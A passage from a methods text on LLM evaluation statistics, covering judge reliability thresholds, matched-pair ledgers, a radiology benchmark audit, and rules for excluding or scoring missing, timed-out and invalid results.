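The formula fails if errors come in clusters. In Zhu and Zhang's comparison of providers, DeepSeek returned the wrong format for one particular request in all ten rounds. Those ten invalid outputs gave only as much information as one. If the pilot shows clusters like this, the evaluator should simulate the gate by drawing whole items, with all their repeats, from the pilot data.

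The first step matters because how much scoring noise is acceptable depends on what the scores are used for. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini score 200 examples per task ten times. The resulting intervals were narrow compared with the gap between strong and weak models but about as wide as the gap between neighbours in the ranking, so the judge was good enough to sort models into broad tiers but not to put them in exact order.

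Many evaluators take their thresholds from convention instead. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable, citing a 1975 psychometrics text. Using a conventional threshold stops researchers from choosing a convenient number, but it doesn't account for what a particular study needs. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that some reliability statistics depend on the set of responses as well as on the judge. The same judge could therefore meet the threshold on one set and miss it on another.

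### Gates that nothing passes and gates that nothing fails

A threshold can be so strict that a failure carries no information. Zhu and Zhang's replay gate allowed one mismatch in 100 replays. A judge with a true agreement rate of 80%, about what they later measured, would pass roughly five times in a billion. Even a judge with a 99% rate would pass only 74% of the time. The judge on the idle private server reached 92.8% when malformed replies counted as mismatches, as the frozen rule required, and would pass about once in 200 attempts. These pass rates assume independent replays.

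A gate can be impossible to pass if the sample is too small. If Usami and colleagues had used 50 pairs of copies, even a judge with zero preferences would have failed, because its upper bound would have been 0.058. A bound below 0.05 requires at least 59 pairs. With their 102 pairs, a judge could show at most one preference and still pass. A judge with a true rate of 2%, well inside the limit, would pass only 39% of the time, so gpt-oss-120b's failure is unsurprising even if its true rate is within the limit. With 485 pairs, a judge with a true rate of 2% would pass more than 95% of the time.

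Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *Contract-Explicit Evaluation*, check for this problem as part of their protocol for comparing systems under different scoring rules. Before the run, they work out whether they have enough cases for their guarantee to be attainable.

Some gates can be passed but settle very few cases. A test that predicts the real outcome better lets a gate settle more cases with fewer mistakes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) calculates how a gate would perform if it used test scores to decide whether to release a change to an AI system. When the scores predicted the real outcome only weakly and the permitted error rate was 5%, the gate approved 0.5% of changes, rejected 0.1% and left the rest undecided. When the scores were a strong predictor, the gate settled 31% of changes, and fewer than 2% of those decisions were wrong. Raising the permitted error rate to 20% with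 the weak predictor would let the gate settle about 16% of changes, but about one in seven of those decisions would be wrong.

If a judge is too unstable for a necessary gate, the evaluator can sometimes combine several calls into one measurement. When Zhu and Zhang simulated this for their rankings, two independent batches of five calls, each combined into a single ranking, produced identical rankings 98% of the time, and batches of nine did so 99.9% of the time. The number of calls and the rule for combining them belong in the freeze, because an evaluator who keeps asking until two replies agree is selecting the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which repeated each question 50 times, found that the benefit of further calls diminishes after about 20.

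Weak gates are harder to notice because a pass gives no reason to investigate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) studied how often extreme values occur. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, all four conditions passed a check on the fit of the statistical model. All four failed a separate gate on sample size, because each had 100 extreme values and the plan required 500. With 30,000 prompts, the difference seen in the pilot shrank to a thirtieth of its size. If the fit check had been the only gate, the study could have reported an effect that was mostly noise.

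An evaluator can test whether a gate is too weak by trying it on an instrument that should fail, such as a program that always picks the first answer. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison. Their decision procedure passed one of its checks, but a trivial procedure that just copied the reference nearly passed too, so the result was little evidence that their procedure was good.

### Whether a pilot compromises the freeze

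An evaluator can set a validity gate's threshold after looking at pilot data without defeating the gate's purpose, as long as the pilot shows how the judge behaves and not which condition is ahead. Measuring how often a judge repeats its verdicts doesn't require knowing which prompt produced which answer, so a script can remove those labels and report only the repeat rate. The evaluator should keep the pilot items out of the main analysis and list every judge and instruction tried in the pilot.

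The evaluator should base the threshold on what the study requires, then use the pilot to check whether the judge can meet it. If the pilot shows 80% agreement and the evaluator then sets the threshold at 75%, the judge will probably pass and the gate can still detect a later deterioration, but nobody has shown that 75% is enough for the study. If the judge can't meet the study's requirement, the evaluator can combine the results of several calls, find another judge or give up the comparison.

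Loosening the requirement after a failure is much harder to justify. Lu and colleagues' procedure failed with its original error limit of 0.10 and passed in a second cycle with a limit of 0.20. They disclose both results, but the second is weak support because they knew about the first when they chose the new limit.

Zhu and Zhang's second campaign had a milder problem, which was that they froze one stage after seeing two development results. They therefore don't describe the campaign as fully preregistered. But they had fixed the replay gate before the replays began, and they are unlikely to have chosen it to favour their results, since it ended their project.

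A small pilot can also give false reassurance. The bad judge in the worked example would produce no invalid outputs in 50 calls about 22% of the time, and none in 100 calls about 5% of the time. A pilot of any size may run on a day when the judge fails less often than usual. Repeating a small set of requests throughout the main run would show whether the judge has become less stable since the pilot.

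Cost is usually a weak argument against a pilot. In Zhu and Zhang's study, 1,000 calls showed that the replay gate could not be met. Those calls cost about 3 yuan and came to roughly 2% of the attempts already made.

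## Matched units and the record that pairs them

A matched comparison needs scores that are both reliable and correctly paired. Suppose a script pairs one word problem's score under prompt A with a different problem's score under prompt B. Both scores may be correct, but the counts of problems that only one prompt solves will be wrong, and so will any test based on them.

### What makes two observations a pair

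The *treatment* is whatever the evaluator changes on purpose between two conditions, such as the wording of a prompt. Two observations form a pair if:

- they concern the same task;
- their inputs are the same except for the treatment;
- the same scorer marks both of them for the same kind of success;
- each comes from the one attempt that the plan allowed under its condition.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) studies steps such as self-checking, which can fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Its method requires the scores before and after the step to measure the same quantity, and the paper notes that using the same scoring rule is not enough to ensure this. For example, an evaluator could mark whether a model's first answer is right, and then whether the model judged that answer correctly. Both scores are 0 or 1 and concern the same problem, but the difference between them doesn't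 show whether the answer improved.

An evaluator can check the inputs in a matched pair by removing the treatment from both and comparing the remaining text. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), language models reconsidered a label after reading reasons attributed to either an anonymous or an expert source. The researchers deleted the sentence describing the source, and the remaining text was identical in all 953 valid pairs. They also required both runs in a pair to start from the same initial label. One pair of Llama runs didn't, so they excluded it from the paired estimates.

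Inputs are harder to keep the same for agents, because an agent's early actions affect what it sees later. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, compared trading agents in two market simulators. One filled every order immediately, while the other added delays and higher costs. Of 450 pairs of runs with the same starting prompt, only 89 (19.8%) had the same sequence of decisions in both runs, and all 89 came from one model that hardly ever traded. Of the pairs that diverged, 61% did so at the first reply, before the simulator could have had any effect.

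Xue then replayed each stored sequence of replies through both simulators, which kept the decisions fixed. The harsher simulator lowered the total return by 0.0170, from a baseline of 0.164. In the independent runs the difference was 0.0135, and the gap between the two figures is small enough to be noise. But the two comparisons estimate different effects. The replay measures only the simulator's direct effect with decisions fixed, while the independent runs also include the agent's reaction to worse trades and random variation between runs. An investor would probably care more about the independent runs, but "paired" describes the replay better.

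### What pairing saves

Pairing reduces the number of items an evaluator needs. In the study of compressed models, Singh calculated how many items it takes to show that a compressed model's accuracy is within 2 percentage points of the original's. On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, it takes 2,164 paired items, or 7,727 if the evaluator ignores the pairing.

The calculation uses two one-sided tests. One has to rule out that the compressed model is at least 2 points worse, and the other that it is at least 2 points better. If each test has a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing, the required number of pairs is

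n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

where m is the margin and d is the share of discordant pairs. On each item, the difference between the two scores is −1, 0 or 1. If the models are equally accurate, the variance of that difference is simply the share of items on which it isn't 0, which is d. With d = 0.14 and m = 0.02, the formula gives 2,164.

For two unrelated samples, the variances of the separate scores add up, so 2p(1 − p) replaces d, where p is the accuracy. The original models' median accuracy on MMLU was 0.492, so this value is 0.50 instead of 0.14, and the calculation gives 7,727 items.

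Pairing therefore helps most when the two conditions usually succeed and fail on the same items. In the word-problem comparison, 25% of pairs are discordant, compared with about 47% if success under one prompt were unrelated to success under the other, so pairing cuts the required sample size by a little less than half. Across the 11 benchmark families Singh examined, pairing cut it by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7.

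A hard benchmark doesn't necessarily need more items. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, needs only 749 pairs because compression switched fewer of its answers between right and wrong (4.8%).

The MMLU figures depend on several assumptions:

- Every score is 0 or 1, and the items are independent.
- The discordant share is 14%, the median of 1,311 comparisons in public records, most of which cover a single MMLU subject. A quarter of the comparisons had 25.9% or more, which would require at least 4,005 pairs.
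- The margin is 2 points. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many pairs.
- The two models are equally accurate. If the compressed model is really 1 point worse, the requirement for a 2-point margin rises to about 8,650 pairs.

Singh also says the requirement gives 80% power, but 80% is the chance of passing each test separately. If the models are equally accurate, each test fails 20% of the time, and the two never fail on the same data, so both pass only 60% of the time. An 80% chance of passing both requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which raises the requirement to about 3,000 paired or 10,700 unpaired items, so pairing still reduces the number of items needed by the same proportion.

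Pairing also shows how often changes cancel out in the overall scores. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different items right. The most extreme case was a set of 198 geography questions, where compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right.

### A ledger worked by hand

A *pairing ledger* (a working name) is a table that lists every planned observation before the run. The run then fills in what happened. Suppose the evaluator tries four of the word problems under both prompts, with one attempt each, and gets this ledger:

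| Row | Problem | Prompt | Prompt hash | Attempt | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P01 | A | 7c1e | 1 | Complete | 1 |
| 2 | P01 | B | e40b | 1 | Complete | 0 |
| 3 | P02 | A | 7c1e | 1 | Complete | 1 |
| 4 | P02 | A | 7c1e | 1 | Complete | 0 |
| 5 | P02 | B | – | 1 | No record | – |
| 6 | P03 | A | 7c1e | 1 | Complete | 1 |
| 7 | P03 | B | 7c1e | 1 | Complete | 1 |
| 8 | P04 | A | 7c1e | 1 | Complete | 0.5 |
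| 9 | P04 | B | e40b | 1 | Complete | 1 |

The pairing key is the problem number. Each hash, shortened here to four characters, covers the instruction but not the problem. In the frozen plan, prompt A has the hash 7c1e and prompt B has e40b. The evaluator runs the checks in this order:

1. **Compare the planned rows with the observed ones.** The plan has eight observations and the run returned eight records, so the totals agree. But P02 has no record under prompt B and an extra one under prompt A. The check has to compare the lists, because totals can hide errors that cancel.
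2. **Look for repeated records.** Rows 3 and 4 have the same problem, prompt and attempt number, but different scores.
3. **Count the rows under each condition.** P02 has two rows under prompt A and no result under prompt B. This check would also catch an unplanned second attempt, which step 2 would miss because its attempt number would be different.
4. **Compare the hashes with the plan.** Row 7 has prompt A's hash, so the model received prompt A both times for P03.
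5. **Check that the contract allows each score.** The contract allows only 0 and 1, so the 0.5 in row 8 fails.

Only P01 passes every check. An evaluator who skipped the checks and averaged the scores would get 70% for prompt A and 67% for prompt B, and neither figure would look wrong. The ledger shows which units are damaged, but how to treat them in the result depends on the estimand.

The evaluator should check for missing and repeated records before removing any. Someone who discards "bad" records first might delete a duplicate because of its score and lose the evidence that the script sent a request twice.

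Which hashes should match depends on the treatment. In a comparison of two models, the hash of the full request should match. In a comparison of two prompts, the hash of the problem text should match, but the instruction's hash should differ, so it makes sense to hash the parts separately. It also makes sense to record the model and settings in their own columns.

### Rules for joining records

An evaluator who controls the run can require a complete grid, with exactly one record for each planned combination of model, task and sample. In a second study, Xue tested whether two models could find planted defects in records of agents' actions. Each of 100 cases came in three versions, with zero, one or two defects, so a matched unit had three members instead of two. With two models and one reply per task, the plan had 600 combinations. All 600 were present exactly once, and the verification program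 rejects any file in which one is missing or repeated. Nine replies were unreadable but remained in the grid, so a complete grid can still contain unusable results.

Singh had to work with public files from other people's evaluations and couldn't require them to be complete. If a key appeared twice, Singh dropped both copies, losing the item but avoiding a choice between two scores. Singh kept an item only if the hash of the full prompt was the same for both models. If fewer than 99% of the items that could be joined passed this test, Singh excluded the whole comparison. The 99% rule makes sense because frequent mismatches suggest that the two evaluations used different prompts throughout, and the few items that happen to match may be unusual.

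In 36 comparisons, the two evaluations had no items in common. The leaderboard still showed an accuracy for each model, and readers couldn't have known that the two figures came from different questions.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* used the first record for each condition where some of its logs had repeated entries. This keeps the unit from being excluded, and it can't favour a result as long as the log's order is reliable. The paper selected the first record before checking whether it was valid. Removing invalid records first could have let a later success replace an early failure.

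Comparisons of several systems also need a rule for which units the systems share. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate cyberattacks using varying amounts of recorded system activity. The paired comparison includes a scenario only if every system has a qualifying run under both conditions, and those runs come from a frozen list. All the systems are therefore compared on the same scenarios, but one system's failed run can remove a scenario for all of them.

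A key can also leave out something important. Xue's program saved replies for reuse, but an early version of its key didn't include the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A request at temperature 0.7 could therefore have received a saved reply from temperature 0. A check for duplicates wouldn't reveal this, because the program would treat the two requests as the same. Xue added the temperature to the key and collected those replies again.

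A sound rule can fail if the code doesn't follow it. Singh's plan required trying earlier runs of a model if the latest run used different prompts. The program tried only the latest run, so it dropped 11 pairs of models entirely. In those pairs, someone had tested the compressed model again later, which is probably more common for popular models. The program also missed 583 comparisons because it couldn't read a newer file format.

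Singh found both faults by writing a new program from the registered rules and using it to check ten comparisons. All 262 recalculated values matched the originals, so the arithmetic was right, but the original program had left out data that belonged in the analysis. Correcting this raised the number of comparisons from 1,254 to 1,807. The number of pairs required hardly changed for MMLU but rose from 750 to 1,184 for GSM8K. Rerunning the original program would have reproduced its errors, so a check of the joining code should start from the written rule.

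### The mispaired radiology benchmark

In *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, Mateusz Kozłowski investigated a project that Kozłowski had designed. The project compared two prompts, A and B, for writing reports on chest X-rays. Five models each wrote reports on 30 X-ray studies under both prompts, for a total of 300 calls across ten conditions. Another model then labelled 14 findings in each report. A matched unit was one finding in one study, so there were 420 units, each with up to ten scores.

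The original analysis joined these scores by list position after deleting the missing ones separately under each condition. Suppose there are only five units and the second condition has no score for unit 2:

| Position in the list | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unit 1 | Unit 1 |
| 2 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| 3 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
| 4 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |

Unit 5 was dropped from the first list to make the lengths equal. Every comparison after the first is now between different units, although the two columns look matched.

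Kozłowski joined the scores again by study and finding, keeping only units with a score under all ten conditions:

| | Joined by position | Joined by key |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 383 | 369 |
| Cochran's Q | 154.73 | 182.29 |
| Comparisons with p below 0.05, out of 45 | 26 | 27 |
| Still significant after Holm's correction | 18 | 20 |

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. Write k for the number of conditions, C for the number of successes under one condition, R for the number of successes on one unit, and T for all successes together. Then

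Q = (k − 1)(kΣC² − T²) / ΣR(k − R)

The numerator of Q measures how much the conditions differ overall. The denominator measures how much they disagree within each unit, and a unit with the same score under every condition adds nothing to it. Mixing up the units tends to increase the apparent disagreement within them, which lowers Q. The rise in Q after rejoining fits this explanation, although the two calculations also used different numbers of units.

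Holm's correction adjusts for the 45 pairwise comparisons among ten conditions. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails.

The counts barely changed, but mispairing could do more damage in other datasets, depending on where the gaps fall and how much the units differ. Kozłowski presents the new figures only as corrected arithmetic. They aren't sound evidence about the models, because they treat 369 findings from at most 30 studies as independent, and two patients contributed two studies each.

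The audit also found that the project's status records were unreliable. Of the 300 planned reports, 297 contained text, one was missing, and two were empty although the log marked them "ok". A ledger should mark an output complete only if it has content, and should use different statuses for an empty reply, a dropped connection and a reply that reached the length limit.

A correct join can't reveal a fault that affects every condition equally. The program rendered four of the 30 X-rays with black and white reversed. Each model received the same reversed image under both prompts, so these pairs were properly matched but didn't test the intended images.

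### When the treatment never ran

The most serious fault was that all 60 calls to Claude meant to use prompt A or B used a third prompt, C. The program loaded C as the default, then tried to replace it with A or B by changing a variable in another file. The part that made the calls had already copied the default, so the change had no effect. The file names, progress messages and result columns were still labelled A or B.

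Joining by key can't repair this. The two Claude columns show how much the model's reports vary when it receives the same prompt twice, and nobody knows what it would have written under A or B. Kozłowski withdrew the project's claims about prompts and model performance. The project hadn't kept the requests, so the finding about prompt C is inferred from the code, but the code makes any other explanation unlikely.

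The audit traces a result through six states and looks for errors between them:

| State | What to establish | What the radiology audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | What the plan called for | Two prompts and frontal X-rays |
| Executed | What the program sent to the model | 60 calls with the wrong prompt and four reversed images |
| Observed | Which outputs the project saved | Two empty reports marked "ok" and one missing |
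| Analysed | Which records entered the statistics, and how they were joined | Scores joined by position |
| Reported | What the manuscript claimed | Model names and main results that changed between corrections |
| Released | What readers could download | An archive with outdated tables, figures and names |

Researchers can correct an error in the analysis if the saved records are good. But if the program sent the wrong prompt, the intended observation doesn't exist, and they have to run the study again.

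This is a retrospective study of one small project, and Kozłowski both designed the project and judged which of its claims survived. It shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. Outsiders can't recalculate the results because the patient data are restricted.

A ledger could have failed to show that the wrong prompt was used if the program had filled in the hashes from the condition labels. Every Claude row labelled A would then have shown the hash of prompt A, and every Claude row labelled B the hash of prompt B. With no missing or repeated rows and only allowed scores, the ledger would have passed all five checks even if neither prompt had reached the model.

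The program therefore has to compute the hash from the actual request, after all substitutions and just before sending it. It should stop if the hash differs from the planned one, or if two conditions that should differ have the same hash. Kozłowski notes that testing a single call this way would have exposed the fault before the project produced 60 reports. The released code includes such a check, but so far Kozłowski has tried it only on invented requests.

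A treatment may have nothing to act on even when the request is correct. In Xue's replay, one model made no trades and had zero return in 358 of 360 records, so changing the simulator could hardly affect its results. Its pairs agree almost perfectly, which could be mistaken for robustness to trading costs. Reporting how often each model traded would prevent that mistake.

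## Duplicate, missing and non-binary results: exclude, count as failure or average

When an evaluator finds a damaged unit in the ledger, they can exclude it, count a missing result as a failure, average the available results, fill in a likely value, or report the full range of results that the missing values could produce. These methods estimate different quantities and can lead to different conclusions from the same outputs.

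### Six treatments of the same 20 problems

In the word-problem comparison, 180 of the 200 problems have one valid answer under each prompt. Suppose the other 20 have an answer only under prompt A, and 8 of those answers are right.

| Treatment of the 20 problems | Prompt A | Prompt B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 120/180 = 66.7% | 105/180 = 58.3% | 8.3 |
| Count B as wrong | 128/200 = 64.0% | 105/200 = 52.5% | 11.5 |
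| Count B as right | 128/200 = 64.0% | 125/200 = 62.5% | 1.5 |
| Average each prompt over the answers it has | 128/200 = 64.0% | 105/180 = 58.3% | 5.7 |
| Fill in B from similar problems | 128/200 = 64.0% | 114/200 = 57.0% | 7.0 |
| Report the worst-case range | 64.0% | 52.5% to 62.5% | 1.5 to 11.5 |

Excluding problems with a missing answer is called a complete-pair analysis. It estimates the difference on the problems with both answers, and that estimate holds for all 200 problems only if the missing answers would have followed the same pattern.

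Counting B's missing answers as wrong estimates how often each prompt gives a correct answer in practice. That suits someone who wants to deploy the system, because a user who gets no answer has not been helped. But if the evaluator's own network lost the answers, the 11.5-point figure includes failures that prompt B did not cause.

Averaging each prompt over its available answers is probably the easiest mistake to make, since many analysis programs skip empty cells by default. The comparison is then between 200 problems under prompt A and 180 under prompt B, so it is no longer fully matched.

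Filling in missing values is called *imputation*. Among the complete pairs, prompt B solved 90 of the 120 problems that A solved (75%) and 15 of the 60 that A got wrong (25%). Of the other 20 problems, A solved 8 and got 12 wrong, so if the same rates held, B would solve 8 × 0.75 + 12 × 0.25 = 9 of them. Treating those nine successes as real observations would make the result look too certain. In *multiple imputation*, a program fills the gaps many times with random draws, analyses each completed table, and adds the variation between their results to the standard error.

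Worst-case bounds need no assumption about the missing answers. Here they are 10 points wide because 10% of problems have no answer under B. If only 1% were missing, the choice of treatment could move the difference by at most 1 point and would hardly matter. If both prompts had missing answers, the width would be the sum of the two shares.

These bounds account for the missing answers but not for sampling error in the choice of 200 problems. Including 95% intervals widens the range to about −5.9 to 18.5 points. The uncorrected McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.002 if B's missing answers count as wrong and 0.69 if they count as right.

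The extremes are unlikely, since B would have to solve all 12 problems that A got wrong, after solving only a quarter of such problems elsewhere. A *tipping-point analysis* is more informative because it shows how many of the missing answers would have to be correct before the conclusion changes. In this example, the p-value is above 0.05 if B would have solved ten or more of the 20, and the imputation predicts nine. An evaluator who reports only the complete pairs, with their p-value of 0.025, therefore makes a fragile result look fairly solid.

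### When it is safe to leave units out

Exclusion is safe if the reason a result is missing has nothing to do with the outcomes. For a matched comparison, it is enough that the reason has nothing to do with the difference between the two outcomes. Statisticians distinguish three situations, and prompt B's gaps could come from any of them:

- The script sent its calls in random order and the server went down for a few minutes. The lost problems are a random sample, so the data are *missing completely at random*, and exclusion only costs precision.
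- The script worked from easy problems to hard ones and the server went down near the end. The lost problems are harder than average, but if prompt A's results capture the relevant part of that difficulty, the data are *missing at random*. The evaluator can then correct for the difference with imputation.
- The model got stuck on problems it couldn't solve and never produced an answer. Whether an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been, so the data are *missing not at random*. No calculation on the remaining data can remove the bias without a further assumption.

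The names are confusing, because data that are "missing at random" can be missing in a very systematic way.

The evaluator can partly test these explanations. Prompt A solved 40% of the 20 incomplete problems and 67% of the others, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The incomplete problems therefore look harder than average, which is evidence against their being a random sample. A test like this can reveal a flaw in excluding them but can't show that exclusion is safe, because it uses only prompt A's answers and the bias depends on the missing answers.

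The cause of the gap is usually better evidence than any such test, and the ledger's status column should show it. The script can also send the problems in random order and alternate between the prompts, so that an outage affects both prompts about equally and isn't concentrated on the hard problems.

If the cause lies outside the system, it is usually best to rerun prompt B on the 20 problems. The lost calls produced no answers, so nobody can have chosen to repeat them because of a disappointing score. If the provider may have changed the model in the meantime, the evaluator should rerun both prompts on those problems and discard the old answers under A.

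### What clinical trials do

Medical researchers have argued about the same choices for decades. In an *intention-to-treat* analysis, they count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the patient stopped the treatment or never started it. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, and removing patients afterwards can undo that. Suppose a trial compares surgery with drugs and leaves out patients who died while waiting for their operation. Surgery will look safer than it is, because equally ill patients remain in the drug group.

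Two reviews looked for the effect of such exclusions in published trials. *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials* (Nüesch et al., 2009) examined 167 trials of osteoarthritis treatments. Trials that excluded some patients tended to report larger benefits, although the interval for the difference included zero. *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials and treatment effect estimates* (Abraha et al., 2015) examined 310 trials in several fields and found clearer evidence of larger effects in those that departed from intention-to-treat. Neither comparison proves that the exclusions caused the difference, because trials that exclude patients may also be weaker in other ways.

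Intention-to-treat is still only one possible estimand. The guideline ICH E9(R1), which the international council that harmonises drug regulation adopted in 2019, asks researchers to define the estimand before choosing an analysis. They have to specify the treatments, the patients, the outcome and the summary measure. They also have to specify how they will handle *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment begins and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists at all. The guideline describes five strategies. Applied to an AI agent that reaches its time limit, they could work like this:

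| Strategy in the guideline | What the evaluator would measure |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The final result, if the agent may run over the limit |
| Composite variable | Success within the limit, so that running out of time is a failure |
| Hypothetical | What the agent would have achieved without a limit |
| While on treatment | How far the agent had got when time ran out |
| Principal stratum | Success on the tasks that both agents would finish in time |

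People who exclude timeouts often hope to get something close to the last row, but excluding them gives the right answer only if a single run shows whether an agent would always finish that task. An agent that finishes half the time will be missing from some pairs by luck and from others because the task was hard.

The guideline also separates intercurrent events from missing data, meaning results that would have been useful but that nobody recorded. An agent giving up is an outcome, whereas the outcome is unknown if the evaluator accidentally deletes the log file. An evaluator who labels both cases "missing" can end up excluding a failure of the system as if it were a technical fault.

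Medical researchers cannot repeat a patient's year in a trial, but evaluators can usually repeat a run that a power cut interrupted. The case for counting every run is therefore strongest for failures that the system itself caused.

### Faults of the infrastructure and failures of the system

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, wrote rules for this distinction. Their software lets a language model control a robot arm, mostly in simulation, and an *episode* is one attempt at one task from one starting arrangement. An episode is invalid if:

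- the simulator fails to start, or a service it needs is unavailable;
- the task or starting arrangement is not the planned one;
- the treatment did not load;
- records are missing;
- a frozen setting has changed.

In a matched comparison, a fault that may have affected one arm voids the whole pair. But if an agent runs out of time, calls or tokens while the simulator is working, the run counts as a failure, because the budget is part of the test.

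Voiding the pair makes sense even if the other arm ran perfectly. A success in that arm has no valid result to be compared with, and scoring the damaged arm as zero would favor one condition because of a fault in the other's run. The word "may" is also useful because an evaluator who had to prove that a fault changed the result would need to look at the result before deciding whether to void the pair.

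The rule for runs that time out matters just as much. One experiment compared an agent given written guidance from an earlier success with the same agent without it. Of 30 pairs, the unguided agent alone succeeded in four, the guided agent alone succeeded in one, and both failed in 25 (exact p-value 0.375). In one of the four pairs, the unguided agent finished in 1,094 seconds and the guided agent ran out of time at about 1,800. If a timeout voided the pair, this case would be discarded, even though slowing the agent down is a harm the experiment should detect.

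In their main test, Chen and colleagues ran each of 40 tasks from 10 starting arrangements. The agent succeeded in 56 of 400 episodes, or 14.0%. Of the 344 failures, 215 were timeouts. Excluding the timeouts would have raised the success rate to 56 of 185, or 30.3%, more than double the published rate.

Three more episodes failed because the simulator's session expired after about 1,800 seconds. This was an infrastructure fault, but the researchers had registered all 400 episodes as the denominator, so they kept the three as zeros and reported 56 of 397 (14.1%) only as a diagnostic. The rule for pairs differs because it serves a different estimand. A success rate over a fixed set of episodes is still easy to interpret with three faults counted as zeros, but a comparison between two arms can't treat a fault in one of them as a loss.

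The expired sessions also show that an infrastructure fault can depend on the agent's behaviour. A session could expire only after an episode had run for about half an hour, and slow episodes usually fail. Successful episodes took 1,045 seconds on average, compared with 1,867 for failures. All three expired sessions came from the set of long tasks, where the agent succeeded once in 100 episodes. They would probably have failed anyway, so excluding them would have slightly inflated the agent's success rate.

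The reverse also happens, when the evaluator's equipment uses up the agent's budget. Chen and colleagues ran up to ten episodes at once, but no more than two requests reached the model provider at a time, so some of the time counted against the agents may have been spent queueing. They recorded no queue timeouts, but queueing can use up a good part of half an hour without causing a timeout.

A time limit that excludes waiting would be fairer. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate limits for clock time and for working time, which is meant to exclude waiting. UK AISI notes in its documentation that, for some providers, working time still includes retries of failed requests. The same limit can therefore be stricter for one provider's model than for another's, and anyone comparing the two should check what working time includes for each.

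*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), a study of how a software tool's design affects the agents that use it, did not count provider errors as results. Of its 7,524 calls to model providers, 35 (0.5%) failed. Wang logged all 35 errors, resumed the incomplete observations, and ended with 2,385 result rows and no duplicates. The program was *fail-closed*, meaning that it could not treat an observation as finished until a real result existed.

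The same study also dropped responses on purpose. In one test, the agent's action took effect, but the program withheld the confirmation to see whether the agent would repeat the action. Tools that identified each action and made a repeat harmless cut such duplicates by 56.9 percentage points. Excluding these cases would remove the behavior the test measures, which is what the agent does after a lost response. A lost reply from the model provider looks much the same in a log, so the program has to record which losses it caused.

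One of Wang's experiments stopped when it reached a spending limit. Wang raised the limit, as the evaluation's budget rule allowed, and resumed the experiment without changing anything else. This is consistent with treating an exhausted budget as a failure, because the limit was the evaluator's and the agents did not know about it. The decision to continue would need more scrutiny if someone had already looked at partial results. Wang fixed the analysis plan before inspecting the combined results for the three models, but did not register it publicly.

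### Invalid formats, timeouts and unfinished attempts

Other studies differ on whether to count invalid outputs as failures or exclude them. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of model and agent software on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products or planning a trip. An output that breaks the required format scores zero on every part of the task. By contrast, the WORTH pilot excluded replies that cited nonexistent sentences, and Thomas and colleagues counted only valid answers in their study of p-hacking.

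Excluding missing results instead of scoring them zero raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. Among six cheap configurations, 7.1% of runs produced no valid output file, compared with 0.3% among four leading ones. The published results imply that excluding those runs would raise the average pass rate from 19.9% to 21.4% for the cheap group and from 51.0% to 51.1% for the leading group, narrowing the gap by about a point and a half. Scoring such runs zero is better for this benchmark because it is meant to measure whether users get work they can use.

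Huang and colleagues discard any attempt that ends in a timeout or an execution error and repeat it until it finishes cleanly. Chen and colleagues would count the same timeout as a failure. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, succeeds in four, fails in two and times out in four. Its success rate is 40% if timeouts count as failures, but the expected rate is four out of six, or 67%, if the evaluator repeats each timed-out attempt until it finishes.

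The 67% may matter to a user who can wait and try again, while the 40% is more relevant to one who has a deadline. For a benchmark of everyday usefulness, reporting the number of repeated attempts next to the pass rate would cover both. Timeouts may have been rare, since the limit of 3,000 seconds (50 minutes) per turn is well above the average running times of 2 to 13 minutes.

Using different rules for different systems is the worst option. *SHOWTELLARENA* (Garg, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested what three products learn from a narrated demonstration of office work by quizzing each one afterwards. It scored attempts that never reached a graded quiz as zero, and it left cases that nobody had tried blank and did not count them.

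| Product | Average score | Attempts with a graded quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Brackett | 83.8% | 83 of 83 |
| Codex | 55.4% | 32 of 32 |
| Claude | 16.7% | 12 of 56 |

Claude had two attempts at each of the 28 shared cases, so its 12 graded quizzes must have averaged about 78%. Its low score therefore comes almost entirely from attempts that broke down before the quiz. Those breakdowns matter to someone choosing a product, but they are weak evidence of how much Claude understood. The 78% isn't a fair measure of understanding either, because the 12 attempts that reached a graded quiz may have been the easy ones.

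The selection was also uneven. Garg and colleagues left out ten earlier attempts by Brackett and six by Codex. Five of the Codex attempts had poor recordings, and in the sixth every answer was empty. They kept Claude's incomplete attempts and scored them as zeros. Counting Codex's empty attempt as zero would lower its score from 55.4% to 54.5%. The change is small, but it comes from a single attempt, and the published sensitivity check covers no other exclusion. The researchers develop Brackett and warn readers not to treat the pilot as a product ranking.

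### Attempts in which the model cheats

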